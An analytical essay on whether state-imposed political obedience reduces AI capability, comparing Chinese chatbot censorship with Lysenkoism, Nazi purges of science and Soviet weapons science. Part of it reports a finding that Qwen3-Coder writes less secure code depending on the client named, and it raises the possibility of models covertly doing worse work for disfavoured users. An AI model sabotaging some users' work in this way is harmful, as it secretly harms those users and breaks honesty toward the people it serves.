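# Can regimes get AI that is both highly capable and politically obedient?

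## What do capability and political obedience mean for an AI system?

Some governments require AI systems, and the people who build them, to conform to an official ideology. China is the best-documented case. Since 2023, its regulators have required public chatbots to "uphold core socialist values". A government that also wants to lead in AI has reason to ask whether this conformity makes the systems worse at everything, at a few things, or at nothing.

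The Chinese company DeepSeek shows why it is not obvious whether AI can be both highly capable and politically obedient. The company reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that its V4 model scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam, a famously hard mathematics contest for North American university students. This took a great deal of computing and a set-up that combined reasoning in ordinary prose with formal proofs that software can check. But when *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) tested models from several countries on hundreds of sensitive questions about China, a later DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, often refused to answer. Airbnb and Uber use Qwen, from the Chinese conglomerate Alibaba, even though, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*, it "has no memory of Tiananmen Square", where the army crushed protests in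 1989.

Capability means how well a system does tasks such as mathematics, coding, research and analysis, measured by tests or by real work. Political obedience means how reliably it stays silent, repeats the official line or acts for the regime when the regime wants it to. Obedience can be hard to tell apart from a lack of capability, because a model scores nothing on a question it refuses, even if it could have answered. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese models can distinguish criticism from attempts to organise people when given a plain sorting task, but still refuse some requests for mild political criticism, so users don't always get the benefit of that ability.

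### How developers build a language model

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what text it produces. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, training adjusts the strength of the connections in a network each time the network makes a mistake. Nobody writes the numbers by hand, and the 1.6 trillion parameters in the larger version of V4 include no line about 1989 that an engineer could simply delete.

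The first and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection. DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the larger V4. A developer can shape the model's politics at this stage by choosing what goes into the collection. It can also do so unintentionally, because ordinary web text includes state media.

Post-training comes next and shapes how the model answers, including what it declines to say. DeepSeek first trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. Each expert learned from good examples and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that meet a set standard. DeepSeek then trained one model to imitate all the experts. Similar methods can teach a model to avoid a subject or to describe it in approved words.

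An external filter is software outside the model that blocks a question or deletes an answer. On 17 November 2026, AIthropology Lab asked DeepSeek, in Spanish, whether Chinese platforms delete feminist posts (*The answers that disappear*, 2026). The model's visible reasoning showed that it had found 29 results, opened five pages and begun to summarise them. Then the text vanished from the screen. A filter probably deleted it, which would mean that the model was answering the question when the filter stopped it.

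DeepSeek's V4 is an open-weight model, meaning the company publishes its weights. Anyone can run or retrain it, and nobody can recall it. Those copies include any restrictions that training has put into the weights, but not the filter on DeepSeek's own website. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the censorship in DeepSeek's earlier R1 model persists across languages and passes to other models trained on its answers, which suggests that the censorship comes from training as well as filtering. Training can harm the model's performance on unrelated tasks because it changes weights that all tasks share, while a filter affects only the tasks it interrupts.

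### Silence, the official line, and service

The least a regime can ask of an AI system is silence, which includes both flat refusals and evasive replies that change the subject. Not every refusal is political, since developers everywhere teach models to decline dangerous requests. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* therefore treats explicit political restrictions as distinct from general bias. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) proposes testing whether a model will answer a question it refused once the political content is removed. If it does, the model probably didn't refuse because the request was dangerous.

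Repeating the official line takes more than refusing to answer, because the model has to produce a position and defend it. This now seems to be the more common form of obedience. Ozerov found that recent Chinese models other than DeepSeek's rarely refuse and often endorse official positions. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that the models gave balanced answers in 17 to 41 percent of cases and otherwise repeated state doctrine, deflected or refused. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, found that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American models did.

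Political obedience in Chinese models is not very reliable yet. CAISI measured the agreement of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model, with party talking points at about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English, according to NIST. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash, another Chinese model, in English whether China violates human rights, its answer began with "Yes."

Acting for the regime is the most demanding grade of obedience. It would include writing propaganda to order, searching citizens' messages for dissent, or quietly doing worse work for the regime's opponents. A model can be good at withholding answers but poor at these tasks. Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, varying whether each one supported or opposed the government and whether it expressed an opinion or tried to organise people. Organising affected refusals more than the side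 taken, and increased them even when the request supported the government. The rules may intend this, since Chinese censors have long worried more about collective action than about criticism, but refusing to help people organise is still far from actively working for the regime.

Some cases are borderline. Ozerov found that some models doing routine, non-political tasks inserted official wording that implies Taiwan is part of China. One of them was OpenAI's latest image model, so the wording alone does not prove that anyone ordered it.

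### Controlling the model and controlling its makers

A regime can try to control the model, through the training and filtering described above, or its developers. In early 2024, Yu's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* reported that Chinese companies had to undergo security evaluations and register their algorithms before a public release. Regulators can also punish a company for its product's output, and officials can monitor what its staff publish or where they travel.

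Control over developers and control over the model can vary independently. A confident company might build a very obedient chatbot with a small team and leave its researchers alone, while a frightened one might lose its best people even though its model still answers freely. Control over developers also shapes the model indirectly. Liu and colleagues point out that a firm which risks punishment for saying too much, and little for saying too little, has a reason to refuse more than the state would. The most damaging effects may therefore come from companies' guesses about what officials want, which are hard to infer from regulations.

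### Four kinds of cost

The most visible drawback of political obedience is worse answers on political subjects. Yu put the same questions to four Chinese chatbots on the open platform Hugging Face, and to three of them on their approved Chinese sites as well. The less restricted versions gave more substantive answers to politically sensitive questions. Asked whether China has the rule of law, Qwen's Hugging Face version gave a decent account, while the version on a Chinese platform followed the official narrative and included garbled phrases such as "the rule of Frosty". This was a small test of early models, and one garbled answer could be chance, but the overall pattern is unsurprising.

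A general loss of ability would be more serious. The system would score lower in mathematics, coding and everything else, perhaps because political training had damaged weights that all those tasks use, or because the developer had removed useful text from the training data.

Spillover falls between these. It is a loss of capability on particular non-political tasks, caused by control aimed at political subjects. The security company Hirundo reported a possible example in October 2026: the security of code written by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder changes with the client named in the developer's instructions. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes that Hirundo publishes its own modified version of the model, and that no outside group had replicated the result as of 1 November. Even if replicated, the pattern alone would not show that political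 control caused it.

Political control can also make development slower or more expensive. Yu noted that DeepSeek had set up a twenty-person group to write test cases for various safety categories, including sensitive topics. Only some of that work was political, but that part took up staff time that could have gone to other work.

A simple sum puts the losses of quality together:

average loss = general loss + (share of tasks touched by politics × extra loss on those tasks)

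Tasks "touched by politics" include political questions and any unrelated tasks that the control spills into, such as writing code for a disfavoured client. Suppose, with invented numbers, that control lowers a model's score by 1 point out of 100 on every task and by a further 50 points on tasks touched by politics. If those are 2 percent of all tasks, the average loss is 1 + (0.02 × 50), or 2 points. A small general loss can thus lower the average as much as a severe political one, because it affects every user on every task. For an analyst of Chinese politics, 60 percent of whose questions are sensitive, the average loss is 1 + (0.6 × 50), or 31 points. The average also ignores how important each task is, so a homework question counts as much as a ruler's question about unrest in a province.

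Delay has to be measured separately, in months and money. A model released six months late because of political checks may score the same as it would have without them, so the sum would show no loss, but its rivals would have spent those six months improving. CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the leading American models, according to NIST, though chips, money and talent could each explain some or all of such a lag.

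### The missing comparison

Every term in the sum compares a system with the same system built without political control. For DeepSeek, that means a system built by the same engineers with the same chips and budget, under a government that did not care what the model output, and nobody has observed such a system.

Comparing Chinese models with American ones is a poor way to isolate the effect of regulation. Liu and colleagues stress that a model's country of origin also reflects differences in training data, design and the developer's own choices, and their results show that even comparisons of refusals can depend heavily on which models are included. Across four Chinese and four American models, the gap in refusals between the two countries was 18.4 percentage points wider for political requests than for non-political requests of similar severity. When they dropped GPT-4o and Gemini, the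 difference became −0.9 points. Even with all eight models included, about a quarter of the possible ways of assigning the labels "Chinese" and "American" would have produced a difference at least as large. Comparisons of ability are even harder to interpret, because chips and money affect test scores far more than they affect refusals.

Comparisons within one model are cleaner, but each measures only part of the capability lost to political obedience. Running a model with and without its company's filter measures only the filter's effect. On 31 October 2026, Interpretic AI, which measured how often Qwen3.8-27B censors its answers to political questions in Chinese, released a version of the model with the censorship removed. Anybody can now give both versions the same mathematics test. But removing the censorship alters the weights, which may raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to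 politics. The comparison also misses any capability lost because Alibaba left text out of pretraining or because engineers moved abroad. An experimenter can instead train censorship into an ordinary model, which provides a proper control group but is less realistic.

### Two opening positions

One view holds that truth and ability cannot be separated. Radio Free Asia's opinion article *Lessons from testing AI on the truth of Tiananmen* (2025) argues that a model can be only as good at recognising truth as its creator. The strongest argument for this view is that a capable model needs an accurate picture of the world, and the facts in that picture are connected, so a false account of 1989 requires further false accounts of the people and policies around it. Either the model never learns the truth and reasons from an inaccurate picture, or it learns the truth and also learns to say something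 else. There is no obvious reason for either habit to stay confined to politics. On this view, political obedience makes a model less capable in general, and the loss grows as the regime demands more.

V4's Putnam score shows that a politically constrained developer can reach a high level of capability, but not whether DeepSeek would have got there sooner or more cheaply without those constraints. *Chinese AI Models Distrusted Over Censorship* (2026), a news agency's account of an article in East Asia Forum, describes censorship as a "stability tax" on China's ambitions. Yet it acknowledges that R1, which refuses about 85 percent of politically sensitive prompts, is strong at mathematics and coding. It documents damage to trust and adoption, which is commercial harm rather than a loss of ability.

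The opposing view is that censorship affects only a small part of what AI does. Marianne Lu, then a Stanford undergraduate, argued this early in the debate in the South China Morning Post's *Risk of censorship to China’s AI leadership ambitions is overblown*. Lu wrote that political rules constrain public-facing chatbots, while most of the economic and military gains will come from elsewhere. One example was a Huawei model for coal mines that checks camera signals for faults, a task that does not involve the Communist Party. Lu also thought that shortages of advanced chips and top researchers would hold China back more than censorship, and that Chinese internet companies had long practice in working under censorship. On this view, the general loss in the sum is close to zero and politics touches a tiny share of tasks.

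This is convincing for the mine, but less so for the way leading developers now work. Lu was writing about separate products for separate industries, whereas V4 combines its experts in mathematics, coding and following instructions into one set of weights, so the same model must both write code and be careful about Tiananmen Square.

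## How much damage did political control do to science in the past?

The Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Mao's China imposed ideology on whole research systems, which no experiment on a single language model can reproduce. Political control harmed science in three ways. A regime can impose a false doctrine on a field, so that researchers have to work from wrong premises. It can kill, drive out or fail to train researchers. It can also cut them off from foreign colleagues and publications. These often happen together, but a regime can control a chatbot's answers without driving out or isolating its developers.

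### Lysenko and Soviet genetics

Soviet genetics was strong and well connected in the 1920s. Its leading figure, Nikolai Vavilov, travelled to about 50 countries to collect seeds for plant breeding. *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky, 2019) says the state supported geneticists because it expected help with agriculture. Then forced collectivisation threw farming into crisis, and the state wanted that help sooner. Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, promised new crop varieties in two or three years, while geneticists asked for four or five.

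Lysenko's technique, vernalisation, was to chill the seeds of winter crops and sow them in spring. Cold does shorten a plant's growing period, but researchers had studied the effect since the nineteenth century without finding that it raised yields. Lysenko claimed that it did, and that the plants passed the change on to their descendants. The resulting doctrine, "Michurinism", was named after Michurin, a dead plant breeder who had held different views. According to this doctrine, genes did not exist and a breeder could "retrain" a plant's heredity by changing its environment. Lysenko also rejected statistics, which would have shown whether his methods worked.

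In 1929 several leading Soviet specialists called vernalisation, a seed treatment promoted by Trofim Lysenko, promising and advised thorough testing. The authorities ignored their advice and ordered its immediate use in 1931. By 1935 it had proved very laborious and sometimes harmful, because fewer of the treated seeds germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies. This explanation appealed to Stalin, who was about to begin the Great Purge, and it meant that each failure of the method counted against its critics.

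Between 1936 and 1938 the Soviet state shot 12 of the 52 full members of the Lenin All-Union Academy of Agricultural Sciences, and Lysenko became the academy's president in 1938. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison in early 1943. At the plant institute Vavilov had led, at least 10 leading researchers were executed or died in prison, 12 more spent years in prison or exile, and more than 26 lost their jobs. Borinskaya and colleagues count 41 biologists who were murdered or dismissed for political and racial reasons in all of Nazi Germany.

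Genetics nevertheless survived in schools and laboratories, and biologists criticised Lysenko openly until 1948. In April 1948 Yuri Zhdanov, head of the Central Committee's science section, attacked Lysenko for suppressing other approaches, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*. Lysenko complained to Stalin, and Zhdanov had to apologise.

Stalin personally reviewed Lysenko's speech to the agricultural academy's August 1948 session. About 700 people attended, and 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In closing remarks preserved as *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science* (1948), Lysenko announced that "the Central Committee of the Party has examined my report and approved it". From then on, disputing Lysenko's theory meant disputing the party. Three of the eight defenders recanted at once and four more later. The eighth, Joseph Rapoport, refused,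 lost his party membership and could not return to science for ten years.

Within weeks, officials were closing genetics laboratories, destroying textbooks and mutant strains, and dismissing staff. Vladimir Strunnikov, who led an official commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 teachers dismissed in the autumn of 1948 alone, 66 of them professors. He put the total dismissed, demoted or removed from leading posts at several thousand. Popular accounts often say that more than 3,000 biologists lost their jobs or their freedom, a figure that leaves out demotions. Nobody knows exactly how many geneticists and agronomists the state shot during the purge.

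The damage to the food supply is even less certain. Lysenko promised Stalin an impossible 15,000 kilograms of wheat per hectare from a branching variety, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800. But the famine of 1932–33, which killed about 6 million people, came before Lysenko had much power and helped him to gain it. Collectivisation, grain seizures and drought affected the same farms as his methods did, so it is hard to say how much grain was lost to each. Some breeders also protected agriculture by lying. Pavel Luk'ianenko had used genetics to produce a high-yielding, rust-resistant wheat, but told the 1948 session that the work followed Michurin.

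The damage spread well beyond genetics. In 1950, official sessions condemned leading work in physiology, cytology and microbiology, and celebrated Olga Lepeshinskaia, who claimed to have seen cells form out of unstructured living matter. This is the nearest historical equivalent to spillover, and it spread through institutions. Officials had found a procedure for settling scientific disputes, and ambitious researchers had seen that denouncing a rival could work. Physics escaped a similar session only because it was important to nuclear weapons.

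Soviet biologists were also cutting themselves off at a bad moment. The world's geneticists had met in Stockholm in July 1948, for the first time since the war, and the discovery of DNA's double helix followed in 1953. *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko* overstates the halt by extending it to all Soviet genetic research until the mid-1960s. According to Borinskaya and colleagues, genetics laboratories opened inside physics institutes in 1956 and 1957, where physicists could protect the biologists. A new genetics textbook appeared in 1963. But teaching and research did not fully return until the party removed Nikita Khrushchev, another of Lysenko's patrons, in October 1964. The man who had chaired the 1948 session then ran the agricultural academy from 1965 to 1978, and a tacit ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s. The prohibition lasted about 16 years, and its effects on institutions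 lasted roughly twice as long.

Soviet genetics was unusual because the state imposed a false doctrine on it. Stalin's police arrested able people in many fields, but in most of these the survivors could keep working from true premises. After 1948, geneticists could do so only if they hid their work.

### The attack on "Jewish physics"

Two German winners of the Nobel Prize in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, made a similar attack on relativity and quantum theory. Their *Deutsche Physik* ("German physics") claimed that Aryans preferred solid experiment while Jews spun abstract theories. Ball's *How 2 Pro-Nazi Nobelists Attacked Einstein's "Jewish Science"* recounts that neither man was good at the new mathematics and that both believed Einstein had stolen their ideas. In 1934 Stark became head of the German Research Foundation, which controlled much of the money for science, and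 promptly cut off funding for theoretical physics. The funding returned two years later, when Stark fell from favour, having also spent the foundation's money on a scheme to extract gold from the moors of southern Germany.

Stark's best-known target was Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, who was neither Jewish nor an opponent of the government. In July 1937 the SS weekly *Das Schwarze Korps* printed an article by Stark that called Heisenberg a "white Jew" and compared him with Carl von Ossietzky, a pacifist whom the Nazis had sent to a concentration camp. Heisenberg appealed to Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, whose mother knew Heisenberg's mother. According to Todorov's *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)*, the SS investigated Heisenberg for more than eight months and interrogated him at its Berlin headquarters. Himmler cleared him in July 1938, reasoning privately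 that "we cannot afford to lose this man", since he could train the next generation.

Lenard and Stark's movement kept Heisenberg out of a professorship in Munich. The post went to Wilhelm Müller, an undistinguished engineer who taught only classical physics, and the dean confirmed that Munich would no longer teach modern physics. Elsewhere, according to Todorov, physicists and the party reached a wartime agreement. The party would stay out of scientific disputes, and physicists could use relativity as long as they avoided naming Einstein in public. Even this rule was not always followed. Gottstein, in *Comment on "Heisenberg in Poland" by Jeremy Bernstein*, mentions owning a 1944 edition of one of Heisenberg's books that names Einstein five times.

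The doctrine failed largely because officials wanted results. Once the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 made atomic power look possible, they could see that the people who understood the nucleus used the "Jewish" theories. *General relativity and the growth of a sub-discipline "gravitation"* (2016) concludes that the attacks never convinced most specialists in relativity, though they may have discouraged young scientists from entering the field. This kind of loss is almost impossible to count, since there is no record of the work that students who chose safer subjects would have done.

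### The Nazi dismissals

The Nazis did far more damage by expelling people. A law of 7 April 1933 forced "non-Aryan" civil servants, including university professors, out of their posts. In chemistry, *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) counted 93 people dismissed by 1941 out of 535 professors and postdoctoral lecturers in Germany and Austria, or 17.4 percent.

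Economists can use the dismissals to estimate how losing scientists affects research because the government chose its victims mainly by ancestry. A department could lose a third of its staff without having been in decline, so a later fall in its output probably reflects the loss itself. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the dismissals with Allied bombing, which destroyed buildings and equipment. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by 0.05 standard deviations, and that effect faded.

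The damage lasted because departments later hired weaker people, according to Moser and colleagues' summary of the research. Waldinger's *Peer Effects in Science* shows that the quality of a professor's own department had no effect on that professor's productivity, although the quality of co-authors did, so demoralised survivors don't explain the lasting decline. Students suffered as well. In mathematics, Waldinger's *Quality Matters* found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the quality of a department's professors made its doctoral students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertations in a top journal and 10 points more likely to become full professors. Good departments train the future staff of other good departments, and a purge interrupts that for decades.

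Moser and colleagues also examined what the United States gained. Of the 93 dismissed chemists, 26 found professional work there. The study compared 60 fields of American patents in which at least one émigré held a patent with 106 in which only other German or Austrian academic chemists had been active. To isolate the effect on American inventors, the researchers left out the émigrés' own patents. After 1933, the number of patents a year by American inventors rose from about 149 to 287 in the average émigré field and from 218 to 249 in the average comparison field. Adjusting for other differences between the fields, they estimated that the émigrés had raised American patenting by 31 percent.

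Émigrés might have moved into fields that were already about to boom. To address this, Moser and colleagues ran a second analysis based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when few can have been planning an American career, and found an increase of 71 percent. The gap between 31 and 71 percent is large, and the estimates become smaller or less certain when the researchers allow for how fast each field was already growing. It still seems fairly safe to conclude that there was an increase and that most of it came from new inventors entering the émigrés' fields, while established inventors did not become more productive.

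These figures are a limited guide to the effects of demanding obedience, because the dismissals had very little to do with it. Eighty-seven percent of the dismissed chemists were Jewish, most of the rest had Jewish spouses, and loyalty would have saved almost none of them. The studies therefore measure the damage from losing people for any reason. A government that demands only conformity loses the people who refuse or leave, and there could be far fewer of them.

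### China's Cultural Revolution

Chinese science had gained people by the start of the 1960s. Wang reports in *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* that about 2,000 scientists returned from abroad between 1949 and 1956, many of them from the United States. The party had also begun to retreat from Lysenko, letting modern geneticists speak alongside his followers at a conference in Qingdao in August 1956. But Wang argues that scientists' standing had improved because they were useful to the state, which had given them no rights and could withdraw its favour at any time.

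In 1966, Mao launched the Cultural Revolution and shut the universities. Some reopened in the early 1970s to students chosen on political recommendation, but admission by examination did not resume until 1977. Most high-school graduates went to work on farms and in factories. *Value choices made, under the context of 'Revolution'* (Hou, 2017) describes how researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences lost their social position, with severe consequences for science. Xu Liangying, a physicist whom the party had already sent back to his home province to do manual labour, nearly died in a suicide attempt in 1968.

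Radicals also attacked Einstein. In 1968 a Mao Zedong Thought study group at the Academy of Sciences, mostly bureaucrats, called relativity "one of the biggest obstacles" to the advance of natural science, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese professor ridiculed over attack on Einstein*. Two years later Chen Boda, one of the leaders of the Cultural Revolution, went to Peking University to demand that criticism of Einstein become a mass movement. It is hard to tell how much harm this did by itself, because a false doctrine harms science through teaching and research, and by then many classrooms and laboratories had stopped operating.

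The numerical evidence is almost all about the missing education:

- Jin, Li and Rousseau (2004) charted the output of Chinese scientists by age using data from 1995 to 2000, and could still see the aftermath two decades later.
- *The long shadow of a large scale education interruption* (2021) estimates that about 17 birth cohorts lost between one and eight years of schooling, with an average of 2.9. For parents who never caught up, an interruption of that length reduced their children's education by 0.87 years and halved the children's chance of completing university.
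- Zhangkai Huang and colleagues, in *Education and Innovation* (2020), studied company heads who turned 18 during the decade, and so had much less chance of attending college. More than thirty years later they were less inclined to spend on research and development, according to NBER's *Disruptions in Education Stunt Innovation in the Long Term* (2020).

All three compare people of different ages or with different schooling, so they miss harm that fell on everyone, such as years without new equipment or foreign journals. None estimates the total damage to Chinese science. Still, the evidence suggests that it was harmed mainly by losing people, mostly because potential scientists never entered the field rather than because scientists emigrated or died.

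Isolation is the least well measured of the three channels, because in each of these countries it came with something worse. A recent and much milder case gives some idea of its effect. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) studied the China Initiative, a 2018 American policy that made it harder for American and Chinese scientists to collaborate. They compared Chinese scientists who had worked with Americans with those who had worked with Europeans, and found that the policy reduced the yearly citations of affected scientists by 6 percent. The loss was greater for highly productive researchers in fields that Americans dominated. A foreign government imposed this barrier, but a barrier imposed by a scientist's own government could do similar damage.

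### How well the comparison with AI holds

Lysenko's doctrine was so destructive because it was wrong about questions that breeders had to answer in their work. China's content rules for chatbots mostly concern history, territory and the party, and an engineer can train an excellent coding model without holding any view on those. The two cases are more alike when the official line covers facts that a task depends on. For instance, a model that has to accept false economic statistics will make bad forecasts from them however well it reasons.

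Lysenko also benefited from slow and ambiguous tests. A harvest takes a season and depends on the weather, and he could report imaginary successes in the meantime. AI developers get much quicker feedback. If political training makes a model worse at mathematics, its developer can find out the same day, and so can competitors if the weights are public. Quick feedback protects abilities that somebody can check independently. It does little for political analysis inside a regime, which may use its official line to decide which answers are correct.

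Luk'ianenko and Heisenberg both said what the regime wanted while doing their work properly. An external filter allows something similar for AI, because it does not change the model. The comparison fits training less well. Luk'ianenko knew which of his statements were for show, but it is an open question whether a model that learns to repeat the official line keeps it as separate from what it uses to solve other problems.

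The evidence on people applies more directly to AI, because AI companies also depend on a small number of very able researchers who can find work abroad. But Waldinger's comparison of people with buildings comes from a time when laboratories were cheap. Frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips, so a shortage of equipment might now matter much more than it did to a German chemist in 1945. Today's controls on Chinese AI researchers are also far milder than mass executions or a decade without university entrance examinations, and we can't assume that the damage falls in proportion to the repression.

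The choice of cases also exaggerates the danger. Historians remember Lysenko because the result was a disaster, and a list of disasters cannot show how often political control harms science. Some attempts at control failed even under similar pressure. East German biologists largely avoided Lysenkoism, while Romania kept it until the mid-1960s. But there is also a bias in the other direction, because quiet losses, such as the physics students who may have avoided relativity, rarely enter the record. A government that steers researchers away from sensitive questions without arresting anyone might do considerable harm before historians had anything to study.

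## Why did the same regimes succeed with bombs, rockets and mathematics?

A year after Soviet officials began closing genetics laboratories, Soviet physicists exploded an atomic bomb. Many American experts had expected it to take longer. Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had run one of the main laboratories of the American bomb project, said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* The Soviet Union also launched the first satellite and trained some of the world's best mathematicians, and China tested a hydrogen bomb during the Cultural Revolution. The rulers needed results in these fields, so they mostly left the technical work alone, even when they harassed the scientists.

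### The bomb and the cancelled physics conference

Soviet physics was already strong when the atomic bomb project began. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a nuclear explosion would need only about 10 kilograms of fissile material. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says the project stayed small until Hiroshima. Two weeks later, Stalin made it the state's highest priority. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or prospecting for uranium. Espionage also helped a great deal, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, passed on a description of the plutonium bomb. Khariton told Holloway that the Soviet team copied the design to save time.

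Lavrentiy Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, oversaw the Soviet bomb project. He knew no physics and suspected the scientists of fooling him. When the first reactor started up in December 1946, he asked how he could be sure it was working. On another visit, a physicist invited him to feel that a piece of plutonium was warm, and Beria objected that somebody could have heated it. The explosion of August 1949 was much harder to fake, but Beria still asked a physicist who had watched the American tests of 1946 whether this one had looked the same.

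Beria could check his scientists' results, so he had less reason to care about their politics. Khariton ran the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos even though he was Jewish, had studied in Cambridge and had a mother in Jerusalem. When a party group came to investigate Lev Altshuler, a physicist who had defended genetics against Lysenko, Khariton told Beria that the laboratory needed Altshuler, and Beria left him alone. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British and American bombs, writes in The New York Review of Books that the antisemitic campaign of Stalin's last months spared Jewish physicists. The physicist Lev Landau remarked that the atom bomb had for the first time proved a defensive weapon. Peierls also says that officials had a list of scientists to arrest if the tests failed. Holloway doubts a similar story, but thinks it shows how the scientists understood their position.

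Physics as a discipline seemed less secure. After Lysenko's victory in August 1948, the ministry of higher education and the Academy of Sciences planned a national conference of physicists for March 1949. University physicists, who resented the academy's privileges, used the preparations to accuse their rivals of philosophical idealism and servility to the West. The organising committee met about forty times, vetted the speeches and reserved a hall for 600 people, but the conference never took place.

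In the best-known explanation for the conference's cancellation, Beria asked Igor Kurchatov, the bomb project's scientific head, about purging relativity and quantum mechanics, and Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on both. Stalin then supposedly said, "Leave them in peace. We can always shoot them later." Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* accepts that Kurchatov's warning stopped the conference. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) likewise argues that the bomb saved physics from the fate of biology. But *We can always shoot them later* (Baxter, 2009), a review of Ethan Pollock's archival study of Stalin and science, notes that the records contain no explicit reason for the cancellation.

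Alexei Kojevnikov, another historian, rejects the story because no document supports it and Kurchatov, who had not yet built a bomb, had limited influence. The decision came from the Central Committee's Secretariat, which handled many routine matters a day. In April 1949 the head of propaganda advised it to postpone the badly prepared conference and named no new date. Kojevnikov suspects that the academy's president, Sergei Vavilov, quietly arranged this. Vavilov's brother, the geneticist Nikolai, had died in prison. Kojevnikov also thinks the conference would have changed who held power in physics without banning any theory. Gerovitch (2001), in *'Mathematical Machines' of the Cold War*, quotes his conclusion that the outcome reflected "physicists' skill – or luck" in Stalinist politics.

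Kojevnikov's account fits the surviving documents better. Usefulness probably still mattered, since the critics on the committee avoided attacking people who worked on the bomb, and the evidence that Altshuler was protected doesn't depend on the disputed story. But military value can't explain why Stalin personally helped to overturn a Soviet Marxist doctrine in linguistics in 1950 and restore conventional scholarship, since neither was needed for weapons.

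The exemption for physics also had limits. In December 1948 a conference in Leningrad resolved to expose the "reactionary and idealistic" theory that the universe is expanding. *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (2012) finds no purge of astronomers, but says that Soviet scientists responded by avoiding cosmology. Working on the bomb did not protect scientists from criticism either. *Cosmology* (2026) describes a party memo of January 1956 that accused Landau, Zeldovich, Igor Tamm and Vitaly Ginzburg of incompetence. Zeldovich, Tamm and Ginzburg had all worked on the hydrogen bomb.

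### Prison engineers and mathematicians

Some of the Soviet Union's best engineers worked as prisoners. The secret police ran design bureaus (*sharashki*) staffed with specialists from prisons and labour camps. Conditions were usually far better than in the camps, and success could bring release. Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, was arrested during the Great Purge and designed the Tu-2 bomber in one of these bureaus. Sergei Korolev, a rocket engineer, spent months at a gold mine in Kolyma, in the far north-east, before joining Tupolev's bureau. He was released in 1944, studied captured German rockets after the war, and led the team that launched Sputnik in 1957.

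The prisons don't deserve credit for this, because the state had arrested Tupolev and Korolev in the first place. The prison bureaus recovered some of the talent that the purge was wasting, but they could not recover Ivan Kleimyonov and Georgy Langemak, who had led Korolev's rocket institute, because the state shot them in January 1938. Korolev had his greatest successes after his release.

Mathematics needed less protection from ideological interference because it was cheap, it underpinned weapons research, and Marxism had little bearing on whether a theorem was true. Stalin seems to have agreed on the last point. When a draft of Lysenko's 1948 speech said that all science was class-based, Stalin wrote beside it, "Ha ha! And what about mathematics?" Mathematicians still took precautions. According to Gerovitch, Aleksandr Aleksandrov separated the "objective content" of a theory from its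 philosophical interpretation. This let him condemn Western philosophies of mathematics while urging Soviet colleagues to develop the formal logic that those philosophies had inspired. Academy physicists defended quantum mechanics in a similar way.

The Soviet regime persecuted mathematicians too. Dmitri Egorov, a founder of the Moscow school of mathematics, died in 1931 after his arrest for religious activity, and in 1936 *Pravda* attacked his former student Nikolai Luzin, partly for publishing important work abroad. Mathematics was also riskier when it touched a subject on which the party had firm views. In 1939 Leonid Kantorovich devised a method for allocating scarce resources in factories, which later helped him win a Nobel prize. Economists resisted it for years because the values it assigned to resources seemed to conflict with Marx's theory that value comes from labour.

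Economics shows what the party could do to a field at the centre of its doctrine. Stalin wanted a textbook that would both praise his decisions and analyse the Soviet economy scientifically. In 1951 more than 250 economists and party members discussed a draft for over five weeks, but according to Baxter they struggled to tell what Stalin wanted to hear. The book came out in 1954, 17 years after the first plans and more than a year after Stalin's death.

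### China's bombs, missiles and satellite

The United States helped China's missile programme by driving out Qian Xuesen. Qian had studied and taught in America and helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 American officials accused him of having been a communist, withdrew his security clearance and for five years would not let him leave the country. He reached China in 1955 and became head of its new missile research academy the next year.

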